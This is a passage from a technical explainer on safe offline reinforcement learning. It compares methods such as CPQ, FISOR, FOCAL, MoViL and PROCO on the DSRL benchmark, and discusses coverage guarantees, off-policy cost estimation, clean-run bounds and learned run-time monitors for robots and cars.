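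Their other experiments show how little a filter guarantees. A simulated quadrotor with an ordinary filter never entered the forbidden zone but crashed in 56% of runs, because the filter's changes to thrust destabilised its flight and the rule covered only the zone. A wheeled robot whose usual route was blocked stopped short of its goal in 20% of runs with the filter and 15% with selection. The robot had safe actions at each step, but they led to a place where the policy could not produce a safe way forward. When the program also simulated whether the policy would keep finding safe actions over the next eight decisions, only 0.4% of runs stalled.

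The safety proof for selection holds however bad the learned score is, but it covers only action sequences that passed the check. If none passes, the controller needs a fallback. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that a tested braking manoeuvre is sufficient when the obstacle is fixed, the model is exact and the start is safe. Some of their experiments instead used an ordinary filter's correction, which is not guaranteed to pass the check. On one assembly task with a learned model, every run that broke the rule had executed such a correction, and there were no violations in the 554 runs that used only actions that had passed the check.

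## What does safe offline reinforcement learning add when unsafe steps carry a cost?

A safety filter needs a rule that a program can apply to any action, including unrecorded ones. A driving archive may have only a cost for each recorded step, such as 1 where the driver broke a rule and 0 elsewhere. If each step also has a reward, such as the distance covered, a program can do more than copy the drivers. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded steps, with no new trials, to search for the policy that would earn the most reward. Safe offline reinforcement learning also limits the policy's cost.

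Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, set out the usual objective, which in the notation used so far is

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ and D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε.

The reward and the limit κ come from the constrained Markov decision process, but the condition on D is new. The behaviour policy π_β is the mixture of drivers who produced the recordings. D measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from theirs, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

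### Joining half of one demonstration to half of another

Two drivers cross a town through the same roundabout. Driver A keeps to the speed limit up to the roundabout, earning a reward of 4, then takes a slow road and earns 2. Driver B speeds to the roundabout, earning 6 with one violation, then takes a fast, legal road and earns another 6. A's first half followed by B's second half would be both fast and safe, though neither driver made that trip.

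| Policy | Reward per trip | Violations per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Clone both drivers | 9 | 0.5 |
| Clone only the safe trip (A) | 6 | 0 |
| A to the roundabout, then B | 10 | 0 |

A program finds the combination by working backwards. For each recorded state s and action a it estimates Q_r(s, a), the total reward still to come if the learner takes a and then follows its policy, and Q_c(s, a), the total cost still to come. It updates both estimates from one recorded step at a time:

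Q_r(s, a) ← r + γ Q_r(s′, π(s′)),  Q_c(s, a) ← c + γ Q_c(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and γ, a number at or just below 1, discounts the distant future. At the roundabout, B's road is worth 6 and A's is worth 2, both at no cost, so the policy takes B's. One step further back, A's way of driving is now worth 4 + 6 = 10 at no cost, and B's is worth 12 at a cost of 1. If the limit is zero, the policy drives like A first. With a limit of 0.5 it could speed to the roundabout on every other trip and earn 11, since the constraint is still only on the average.

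*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) argues for keeping unsafe recordings because removing them would also remove the high-reward steps they contain. Joining part of A's recording to part of B's requires a state that both drivers share. If B reaches the roundabout much faster than A, and the quick road depends on that speed, A's car cannot continue as B's did. Two long recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so in practice the program relies on a network to treat similar states alike.

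### Why the policy has to stay near the recordings

Suppose a third road leaves the roundabout and nobody in the archive took it. The network still produces estimates for it, perhaps a reward of 9 and no cost. A policy that maximizes estimated reward will choose this road because the estimate is too high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one trip would correct the error, but an offline learner cannot make that trip. The limit on D keeps the policy near actions whose outcomes appear in the recordings.

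Liu and colleagues point out that small errors in estimated reward seldom matter much, but a cost limit turns small errors in estimated cost into large changes in behaviour. If the estimate is slightly too low, the learner can exceed the limit, and if it is slightly too high, the learner gives up reward unnecessarily.

The simplest design combines two standard penalties, one on cost and one on distance from the data, and adjusts the weight of each automatically. Xu and colleagues argue that the two can be incompatible. If half of the recorded actions in some state are unsafe, a policy that must reproduce the recorded proportions will act unsafely half the time in that state. In their tests of one such combination, the two weights rose alternately, and the reward hardly influenced the policy. Later designs therefore try to keep the policy to recorded actions without making it match how often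 each one occurs.

### Pessimistic cost estimates

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the method of Xu and colleagues, treats every unfamiliar action as if it were unsafe. It has three steps:

1. **Raise the cost of unfamiliar actions.** A separate network learns what the recorded actions look like in each state. When the policy proposes an action that this network finds unlikely, training pushes its estimated cost above the limit. Recorded actions keep their ordinary estimates.
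2. **Ignore reward that lies beyond an unsafe action.** The update for reward becomes r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ] · Q_r(s′, a′). The bracket is 1 if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise, so an unsafe continuation counts as worth nothing.
3. **Choose the best of the rest.** The policy maximises the same product, 1[Q_c ≤ κ] · Q_r.

In the example with a limit of zero, B's value drops from 12 to 0 because its speeding has an estimated cost of 1. That leaves A with the highest value, 10. The value of the unexplored third road also becomes 0.

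Xu and colleagues prove that, after enough training, the estimated cost in every recorded state is within the limit, and the reward is close to that of the best safe policy the data support. This guarantee covers only the estimated cost, so the policy could still be unsafe if the network underestimates the real cost. They tested CPQ on three simulated robots that had to move forward without straining their motors, and half of the two million recorded steps came from a policy that exceeded the limit. CPQ achieved a higher reward than the other offline methods tested while staying within the limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the method's first step had misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

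### Reweighting the recorded steps

COptiDICE, a method from 2022, asks how often a better policy would have taken each recorded step. It gives every step a weight, which is the new policy's frequency divided by the frequency in the data. In the two-driver example, each half-trip occurs 0.5 times per recorded trip. The joined policy drives A's first half and B's second half once per trip, so these have weight 2 and the other halves have weight 0. The expected reward follows directly from the recordings:

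0.5 × 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 × 6 = 10,

and the same sum over costs gives zero.

The weights must also be consistent: the new policy must enter the roundabout as often as it leaves. Otherwise the program could put all the weight on B's second half, even if the policy had no way to get there. The program searches for the consistent weights with the highest reward within the cost limit, then clones the recorded actions in proportion to those weights. Because it only reweights steps that somebody took, it doesn't need to estimate the value of the third road. But it has to learn the weights with a network, and errors in the weights distort the estimates of both reward and cost.

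### Asking for a reward and a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (2023) is a sequence model, the kind of network that predicts the next word of a text, and it does not use value estimates. It predicts the next action from the preceding states and actions, plus the total reward and cost over the rest of the recording. At run time, an engineer enters the desired reward and the permitted cost, and the model produces actions that accompanied similar totals in the data. The same network can therefore serve several cost limits without retraining, which Liu and colleagues found other kinds of method could not do effectively.

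Such a model has more difficulty joining parts of different recordings. At the start, A's recording is labelled "6 at no cost" and B's is labelled "12 at a cost of 1". If the engineer asks for 10 at no cost, no recording matches, and the model has to generalise. At the roundabout, a request for 6 more does match B's second half. Also, if a reckless manoeuvre happened to end well, its recording has a low cost, so the model learns the manoeuvre as a way to stay safe. Liu and colleagues report that the method struggles on complex tasks with a lot of randomness.

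### Finding the states from which safety can be kept

FISOR (2024) replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint that applies at every step. Before it learns a policy, it estimates from the data which states are in the unavoidable-failure set. Keswani and colleagues use the same procedure and describe it in detail. Each state gets a number h, which is −1 if the state has no cost and 25 if it has one. The value V(s) is the highest h the system will meet from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible, so a negative V means it can still stay safe. A car travelling at 20 m/s has a V of 25 when it is 20 metres from the fallen tree. At 26 metres, the highest h it will meet is −1 if it brakes hard and 25 if it accelerates, so V is −1.

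The estimate for an action is

Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − γ)h(s) + γ · max(h(s), V(s′)),

which carries a future violation back through the recordings one step at a time. V(s) should then be the lowest Q_h of any action available in s. A search over all conceivable actions would turn up unfamiliar ones with wrongly low estimates, so the program fits V to the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error. It gives a weight ω to actions with estimates below V and 1 − ω to those above, which pulls V towards the lowest.

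V does not reach the lowest, however. If half the recorded actions in a state lead to −1 and half to 25, then with ω = 0.9 the best fit is

(0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1.6.

The state counts as doomed even though half the drivers got through it safely, but this error is at least cautious. At this ω, V turns negative only when about 74% of the recorded actions are safe.

Once FISOR has sorted states by whether safety can be maintained, it doesn't need a penalty weight to balance reward against safety. In states where safety can be maintained, it trains the policy to maximize reward using only actions that maintain it. In the other states, it trains the policy only to reduce the violation. FISOR uses a diffusion policy to generate actions.

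### How the older methods compare on the DSRL benchmark

The standard test for safe offline reinforcement learning is DSRL, the same benchmark on which cloning only the safe trajectories kept 31 of 38 tasks within the cost limit. Its tasks come from three simulators. In SafetyGymnasium, small wheeled robots reach goals, press buttons, push boxes or drive in circles among hazards, and five other robots run or swim under a speed limit. In BulletSafetyGym, a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot run down a corridor or circle inside a safe zone. MetaDrive's driving tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities, and assign a cost to collisions and to leaving the road.

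As in the test of deletion, each cost score is the cost divided by the limit, averaged over three limits. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the limits as 10, 20 and 40 for the driving and BulletSafetyGym tasks and 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium. Averaging can hide a violation. A policy with a cost of 15 at all three driving limits scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average to 0.875, so it counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

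Liu and colleagues' main results cover 23 of the tasks:

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Reward, SafetyGymnasium | Reward, BulletSafetyGym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe trajectories | 19 of 23 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 13 of 23 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| CPQ | 11 of 23 | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 7 of 23 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

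None of the three more elaborate methods was as reliable as deleting the unsafe trajectories and cloning the rest. The sequence model came closest to a useful compromise. It earned far more reward, and although it sometimes exceeded the cost limit, its cost was always less than twice the limit. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit on one button-pressing task. In driving, CPQ had almost no cost but earned a negative score, which means less reward than the worst result on record for the task, presumably because the car barely moved.

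The benchmark also tests how methods handle bad labels, a likely problem with human data. Liu and colleagues marked some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and raised their rewards. Several methods then performed much worse. On the SafetyGymnasium tasks, for example, CPQ's reward fell and its cost rose.

### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 change

Recent studies mostly use stricter limits, commonly 5 or 10 units of cost per run. This matters when comparing scores, because a driving policy's cost score under a single limit of 5 is 3.4 times its score under the three original limits.

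Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change how the price on cost is set. Their method, O3SRL, folds cost into the reward,

r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ),

where (1 − γ)κ is one step's share of the permitted cost. Any ordinary offline learner can maximise r′. The usual way to adjust λ is to estimate how much the current policy would cost, and errors in that estimate accumulate over the rounds. O3SRL instead keeps five candidate values of λ between 0 and 5, each with a probability. It draws one, trains for ten steps, and shifts probability towards the values under which the policy scores worst. If the policy is overspending, those are the high ones.

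On eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. FISOR exceeded the limit on two tasks, and cloning only safe trajectories exceeded it on seven, even though every trajectory it copied was within the limit. O3SRL also earned a higher average reward (0.51) than FISOR (0.37) or safe-only cloning (0.46). Chemingui and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best solution, but the proof covers an average of all the policies produced during training, and the implementation they tested keeps only the last one.

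Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, return to sequence models and add learned estimates of reward and cost as a penalty during training. In principle, this lets the model judge combinations that no single recording contains, which the Constrained Decision Transformer could not do. They report better results than strong earlier methods across the 38 DSRL tasks, and the model adapts to new cost limits without retraining.

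Keswani and colleagues keep FISOR's way of sorting states but change how the policy learns from the estimates. FISOR imitates recorded actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage over the alternatives. If the weight is e^(3A), where A is that advantage, overestimating A by 1 makes the action count about 20 times as much. Their method, FOCAL, moves each recorded action slightly in the direction that improves the estimate, so an error has only a proportional effect. At run time, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those it estimates to be unsafe and takes the most rewarding of the rest. It took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps of a simulated walking robot, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR's diffusion policy.

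Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change how states are sorted. Their method, MoViL, starts with all states that have no cost. In each round it keeps a state if the demonstrators' next step had an estimated chance of at least 10% of staying inside the current set without a violation, or if a recording shows a long enough safe stretch from that state. After k rounds, the set should contain the states from which safety can be kept for k more steps. Because the labels are yes or no, discounting doesn't weaken the effect of a distant violation as it does in FISOR.

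Wang and Zhang checked the result on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to solve numerically. MoViL wrongly classified 0.6% of the safe states as unsafe, compared with 5.5% for FISOR. MoViL's map was more accurate, but it also classified 0.4% of the unsafe states as safe, a dangerous error that FISOR did not make.

MoViL trains a policy to imitate the highest-reward fifth of the low-cost trajectories, then checks each action the policy proposes with a learned safety score. If an action fails, MoViL executes whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, even if that candidate also fails the check. MoViL stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all 17 tasks. Its average reward was 0.56 on the robot tasks and 0.58 on the driving tasks, compared with 0.43 and 0.40 for FISOR.

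### How safe the safest methods are

Keswani and colleagues compared old and new methods on 26 tasks, with a cost limit of 10 for SafetyGymnasium tasks and 5 for the rest. One of the methods was LSPC, from the 2024 paper on latent safety constraints. LSPC learns a compact code for actions and restricts the policy to the part of the code that represents safe actions.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Reward, SafetyGymnasium | Reward, BulletSafetyGym | Reward, MetaDrive |
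|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | 0 of 26 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| COptiDICE | 2 of 26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 10 of 26 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| CPQ | 12 of 26 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| LSPC | 15 of 26 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| FISOR | 26 of 26 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 26 of 26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Both methods that stayed within every limit first identify the states from which the agent can remain safe. Compared with cloning all the data, FOCAL earned 4% less reward on the SafetyGymnasium tasks, 25% less on BulletSafetyGym and about an eighth less in driving. The loss varied by task within each group. FOCAL earned almost no reward on the two button-pressing tasks, and on the swimming task it earned 0.13, while LSPC earned 0.62 and also stayed within the limit.

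Each cost score averages three training runs, so it can be within the limit even when one of the trained policies exceeds it. On one navigation task, FOCAL's cost is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that wide means one of the three policies had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit while the others had almost none. O3SRL's cost on the drone's running task is 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18, which implies that one policy's cost was about twice the limit and the others' were again close to zero. An engineer who trains only once could deploy a policy that far over the limit.

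Results for the same method also differ between research teams. On the drone's running task with a limit of 5, FISOR scored 0.55 in tests by Keswani and colleagues and 2.52 in tests by Chemingui and colleagues. On an easy road in dense traffic, FISOR's average cost per run was 1.25 units in tests by Keswani and colleagues and 12.6 in tests by Wang and Zhang. Differences this large can reverse a ranking, and all three teams were also proposing competing methods.

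### Learning with almost no unsafe examples

All of these methods need recordings of unsafe steps to learn which states are dangerous. If nobody in the archive ever broke the rule, every cost is zero, V is −1 everywhere, and the program doesn't learn to avoid anything. Careful people produce such archives. For example, if an operator stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle, the recording ends in a state with zero cost, even though a collision was about to follow.

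In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed all the unsafe data from 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks but left in states from which a violation was inevitable. Trained on the remaining data, FISOR exceeded the cost limit on all 17 tasks, with an average cost 10.7 times the limit. Plain cloning also failed on all 17, at 4.4 times the limit, because the data still included the steps leading up to each violation as examples to copy.

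Their remedy, PROCO, replaces the missing examples with a description of the rule in ordinary language and some imagined accidents:

1. A language model reads what the task is, what the state's numbers mean and what counts as unsafe. It writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also have a cost.
2. The program tests this function on at most 100 real unsafe steps, all of which it should flag, and on the safe data, of which it should flag only a moderate share. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
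3. Several networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state. Starting from recorded states, the program uses them to simulate short continuations with some random variation, and keeps those that end in a violation.
4. An existing method such as FISOR learns its safety estimates from the recordings and the simulated violations together. It still learns reward and behaviour from the recordings alone.

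The strict cost function makes up for imperfect prediction. Xue and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens with the prediction error multiplied by the number of steps between a doomed state and the violation. The strict cost function places the boundary further out, so the simulation reaches it in fewer steps and the guarantee weakens less.

They combined PROCO with three methods, including CAPS, which normally switches between policies trained for different balances of reward and cost:

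| Method | Tasks within the limit, alone | With PROCO | Reward, alone | With PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Safety improves greatly, but most of the skill is lost. FISOR's reward fell by more than 70%, and on several tasks the safe policy accomplished almost nothing. Some of the lost reward had come from breaking the rule, so the fall overstates the loss of legitimate skill. When Xue and colleagues gave both versions more real violations, PROCO's advantage shrank, and with all of the original unsafe data it added safety but reduced reward. These methods can therefore use people's unsafe actions if someone has labelled them. If the data contains no unsafe actions, someone must be able to state the rule in words.

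### When only whole demonstrations are marked unsafe

Labelling single steps takes a lot of work, and often a reviewer can say only that a trip as a whole was bad. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) estimates a cost for each step from a few trips marked unsafe and a large unmarked collection. A network gives every step a cost between 0 and 1, and is trained to make the discounted total C higher for a marked trip N than for an unmarked trip U by maximising e^C(N)/(e^C(N) + e^C(U)). Steps that are equally common in both groups don't help to separate them, so the network learns to assign higher costs to steps that are typical of the marked trips. The policy then clones the unmarked trips with a penalty on this learned cost. Over six DSRL tasks it was safer than the other methods tested, and about as safe as a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the true costs, though it did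 worse as the number of marked trips fell from 50 to 5. *OSIL* also assumes that the unmarked trips are skilful. *SafeDICE* (2023) estimates how often a safe policy would visit each state and action, and assumes that every unmarked trip is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe. *SafeMIL* (2026), by the same three researchers as *OSIL*, compares groups of trips instead of single trips. A large enough unmarked group very probably contains at least one safe trip, while a marked group contains none, and the network learns step costs that distinguish the two kinds of group. The policy then clones only the behaviour that these costs identify as safe.

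## What can be promised about a learned policy before it is used?

Researchers can run an offline policy in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, to find out whether it exceeds its cost limit. Before a learned policy drives a real car, an engineer has only the old recordings, a limited number of supervised trials, and perhaps a monitor that tracks the policy's behavior as it runs.

### What the recordings alone can prove

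Any proof from recordings depends on coverage, and the usual measure of coverage compares two frequencies. Let μ_D(s, a) be the share of recorded steps at which the demonstrators were in state s and took action a. Let μ_π(s, a) be the share of its own steps that the new policy π would spend on the same pair. The coverage coefficient, or concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio between them:

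C_π = max μ_π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a), over all states s and actions a.

A policy that behaves exactly like the demonstrators has a coefficient of 1. In the example of the two drivers at the roundabout, the policy that joins the first half of A's trip to the second half of B's drives each of those halves twice as often as it appears in the recordings, so its coefficient is 2 if all half-trips are equally long. A policy that takes the third road, which nobody in the archive took, has an infinite coefficient.

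Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, prove a representative guarantee. Translated from their notation into rewards and costs, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy satisfies

average reward ≥ average reward of the best policy within the limit − ε,

average cost ≤ limit + ε,

where both averages are per step and discount the future. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors,

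ε = C* √(log(M/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of recorded steps and C* is an upper bound on the coverage coefficient of that best policy. M grows with the number of policies and estimates that the program can choose from. If C* doubles, the same ε takes four times as much data. The theorem assumes that

- the recorded steps are independent draws from one fixed distribution;
- the recordings cover what one optimal policy does, and the engineer knows the bound C*;
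- some policy stays within the limit with room to spare;
- the program's class of value functions contains the true values of every policy it considers, and its class of weights contains the right ones for the optimal policy.

Driving archives fit most of these assumptions poorly. Successive steps of a trip depend on each other, C* describes a policy that nobody has found yet, and the data cannot confirm that a network can represent the true values. Even if every assumption holds, the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by ε, so an engineer who needs it to stay within the limit has to train against a stricter one.

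Earlier theorems required data with broader coverage. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) uses a self-adjusting penalty on cost and estimates each policy's cost from the recordings. While the penalty is low, the algorithm evaluates reckless policies that few demonstrators resemble, so the proof needs data that cover every policy the program might try. The bound also multiplies the error of the cost estimates by a factor that grows with the horizon. For a discount γ of 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, that factor is about 1,000 before accounting for coverage. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) reduced the requirement to partial coverage for systems with a linear structure, and Ko and colleagues extend this to general function classes.

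In a test by Le and colleagues on a small grid with holes in the ice, the learned policy fell in less often and reached the goal more often than the policy that produced the data. That policy took the shortest path, with random wrong moves mixed in. Such data cover the grid well, but recordings of careful drivers would not include random wrong moves. Ko and colleagues tested their method on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. It stayed within the average cost limit on all of them, but its mean reward was 0.30, against 0.52 for cloning only the safe trajectories. On the four-legged robot's two tasks it earned almost no reward.

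If a policy takes actions that the demonstrations don't cover, its cost can't be measured from them. Suppose two towns differ only in the third road, which is harmless in one and ends at a broken bridge in the other. If nobody has driven that road, the towns' records are identical, so any estimate based on them will be the same for both towns and wrong for at least one. Pessimistic methods such as CPQ avoid the road, which is prudent but doesn't show whether it is safe.

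More data of the same kind may not help. Le and colleagues give the example of a "combination lock", a task that only one exact sequence of actions completes. If the demonstrators choose at random between two actions at each step, about one run in a million completes a 20-step lock, and the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the lock.

### Testing a new policy on old runs

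An engineer who has a finished policy can ask an easier question: is this one policy's cost below the limit? Recordings of other people's driving can answer it if each run gets a weight for how much more, or less, likely the new policy is to produce it. The weight of a run is the product, over its steps, of

π(a | s) / π_β(a | s),

the new policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the demonstrators'. The average of weight times cost then estimates the new policy's expected cost without bias.

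Suppose the new policy rolls with probability 0.1 at the stop sign where 70 of 100 drivers rolled through. Each rolling driver gets the weight 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, and each stopping driver gets 0.9/0.3 = 3. With a cost of 1 for rolling and 0 for stopping, the estimate is (70 × 1/7)/100 = 0.1, which matches the new policy's true expected cost. The method needs the demonstrators' action probabilities, which have to be estimated for human drivers, and it works only if the demonstrators sometimes took each action the new policy may take.

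An estimate from 100 drivers can be too low by luck, so a safety test uses an upper confidence bound. One choice is Student's t-test:

U = mean + t · (standard deviation)/√n,

where t is about 1.66 for 95% confidence and 100 runs. For the stop sign this gives 0.111. The policy would pass with a limit of 0.12 and fail with a limit of 0.1, although its true rate is exactly 0.1.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general procedure around such tests:

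1. Split the data in two.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass.
3. Use the other part to compute the upper bound on the candidate's cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a program that searches through thousands of policies will find some that look safe on the data it searched with. The fourth step is unusual because machine learning algorithms nearly always return something. When no candidate passes, *SNPL* (2025) returns the existing policy instead, but its safety proof holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

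The procedure guarantees that its probability of returning a policy over the limit is at most δ, usually 5%. This does not mean that 95% of the policies it returns are safe. If every candidate an engineer tries is unsafe, the test rejects at least 95% of them, but any it accepts are unsafe.

Thomas and colleagues tried a variant on simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets how much insulin to inject before a meal, each day is one run, and the cost measures low blood sugar. The program may change the treatment only if it calculates with enough confidence that low blood sugar will not become more common. In 200 trials, the program never made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. An ordinary learning program often made low blood sugar worse, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. Safety here meant doing no worse than the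 current treatment. The same standard would allow a driving policy to break rules as often as the drivers it is compared with.

The t-test is also only approximate, since it treats the average as normally distributed, and for rare accidents this can fail badly. If no recorded run contains a crash, every weighted cost is zero, the standard deviation is zero, and the upper bound is zero as well, whether there were ten runs or ten thousand. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption. In the form that Niekum, in the lecture slides *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, gives, the margin is

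b √(log(1/δ)/2n),

where b is the largest value that weight times cost can take. At the stop sign b is 1/7 and the bound comes to 0.117, slightly more cautious than the t-test.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to language models. The new model can answer held-out prompts itself, so the test needs no reweighting. But a second model, trained on people's judgements of harm, scores the harm in each answer, so the bound limits that score rather than harm itself.

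### Why long tasks defeat reweighting

A stop sign involves one decision, but over a whole trip the ratios from each step multiply. Suppose the demonstrators brake at half of all steps and the new policy brakes at 55%. Each braking step then contributes a ratio of 1.1 (0.55/0.5), and every other step contributes 0.9 (0.45/0.5). After 100 steps, a run in which the driver braked throughout has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, while a run without braking has a weight of about 0.00003.

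Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible weight, b. When b is 13,800, a margin of 0.1 requires about 28 billion recorded runs. That figure is too pessimistic, because almost no one brakes 100 times in a row, but the typical spread of the weights also grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their mean square rises by 1% per step, reaching 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000. The usual rule of thumb is to divide the number of recorded runs by this mean square to get the equivalent number of runs of the new policy. By that rule, 10,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each give about as much information as half a run of the new policy.

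It is harder to certify a policy from recordings of demonstrators when it behaves very differently from them, so the more common an unsafe action was among the demonstrators, the harder it is to certify a policy that never takes it. For example, suppose a policy that always stops is evaluated on recorded trips with ten stop signs each, where drivers stopped 30% of the time, independently at each sign. A trip with even one rolled sign gets a weight of zero, because the new policy would never have rolled through it. Only about six trips in a million count, each with a weight of 169,000.

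In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove that under mild assumptions the variance of plain importance sampling always grows exponentially with the horizon. Other estimators weight single steps by visiting frequency, as COptiDICE does, and in some cases their variance grows only with the square of the horizon. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also construct two-step tasks in which the supposedly better estimators do worse. In practice the visiting frequencies have to be learned, which brings back the assumptions that reweighting was supposed to avoid.

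Le and colleagues drop the weights. They hold the policy fixed and estimate its cost backwards, one recorded step at a time, as offline reinforcement learning does. On a car-racing game with images as input, this was clearly more accurate than reweighting. However, the errors no longer average out as the data grow. If the network cannot represent the true costs, or the recordings don't cover the policy, the estimate can be wrong while appearing precise.

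### Counting clean runs

The direct alternative is to run the policy and count. If its true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is very nearly

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. So 300 clean runs support a claim of at most 1%, and a claim of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean runs. At ten minutes each, those take 5,000 hours. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

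Many results in the field look weaker by this rule. The racing expert with a run-time filter had no violations in 120 runs, which by itself supports only the claim that the violation rate is below 2.5%. The DSRL benchmark tests each trained policy on 20 runs, and even 20 runs without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 14%. Trials serve mainly to check the proof's assumptions when a filter has a valid proof, but they are the only evidence for a policy without one.

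The arithmetic applies to one fixed policy. An engineer who repairs the policy after a failure has a new policy and must start counting again. Retraining with the same method also produces a new policy, and in the racing study safety varied from one trained network to the next. The arithmetic also fails when an engineer tests several policies and selects one that passes. A policy with a 1% violation rate has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation, but if an engineer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one does so is almost two in three.

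Above all, the bound holds only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose a car never breaks a rule on dry roads but breaks one in 10% of runs on wet roads. If 1% of the test runs are wet, its violation rate in testing is 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. In a town where 30% of trips are wet, its violation rate is 3%, three times the 1% bound from the test.

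The bound also depends on how well the test covers the situations that arise in use. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test, so the bound becomes 3k/n. Wet roads are 30 times as common in that town as in the test, so k is at least 30, and 300 clean runs give a bound no lower than 30%. If a situation never came up in testing, k is infinite and the clean runs give no bound on violations there. Engineers can get a tighter bound by testing wet and dry roads separately, if they think of the distinction beforehand.

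### Learning where a policy can be trusted

A count of clean runs gives one number for all conditions combined. A run-time monitor checks each state and action as it occurs, and can intervene when the policy is in a situation it can't handle. Filters built from a known model do this with a proof of safety, but such a model is rarely available for a robot arm that works from camera images. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) learns the monitor from simulated failures of the policy itself.

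They start with a cloned policy that picks up a piece of candy, or picks it up and puts it in a bowl, trained on 45 demonstrations per task. The monitor takes about three hours to build:

1. From 100 photographs, a program reconstructs the workspace as a realistic three-dimensional scene, a "digital twin" in which the policy can fail without breaking anything.
2. The policy runs about 500 times per task in this scene, with objects shifted by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees, and with noise added. About 40% of the runs fail.
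3. A network combines three scores into one number h: whether the camera can see the object, whether the view resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. It learns to change their weights during the task, since the gripper is bound to hide the object at the moment of grasping.
4. A second network learns Q(s, a), the lowest value of h to expect from here on, through the rule Q(s, a) = min(h(s, a), γ Q(s′, π(s′))).

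If Q is zero or more, the robot carries out the policy's action. If Q is negative, the program nudges the action in the direction that raises Q fastest, stopping when Q is no longer negative or after ten nudges. The calculation resembles FISOR's estimate of the states from which safety can be kept, but TAIL-Safe estimates how this particular policy will fare rather than what the best available action could achieve.

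| Task | Runs per condition | Success without monitor | Success with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, simulated | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Picking and placing, simulated | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Picking, real robot | 50 | 25% | 100% |
| Picking and placing, real robot | 50 | 20% | 100% |

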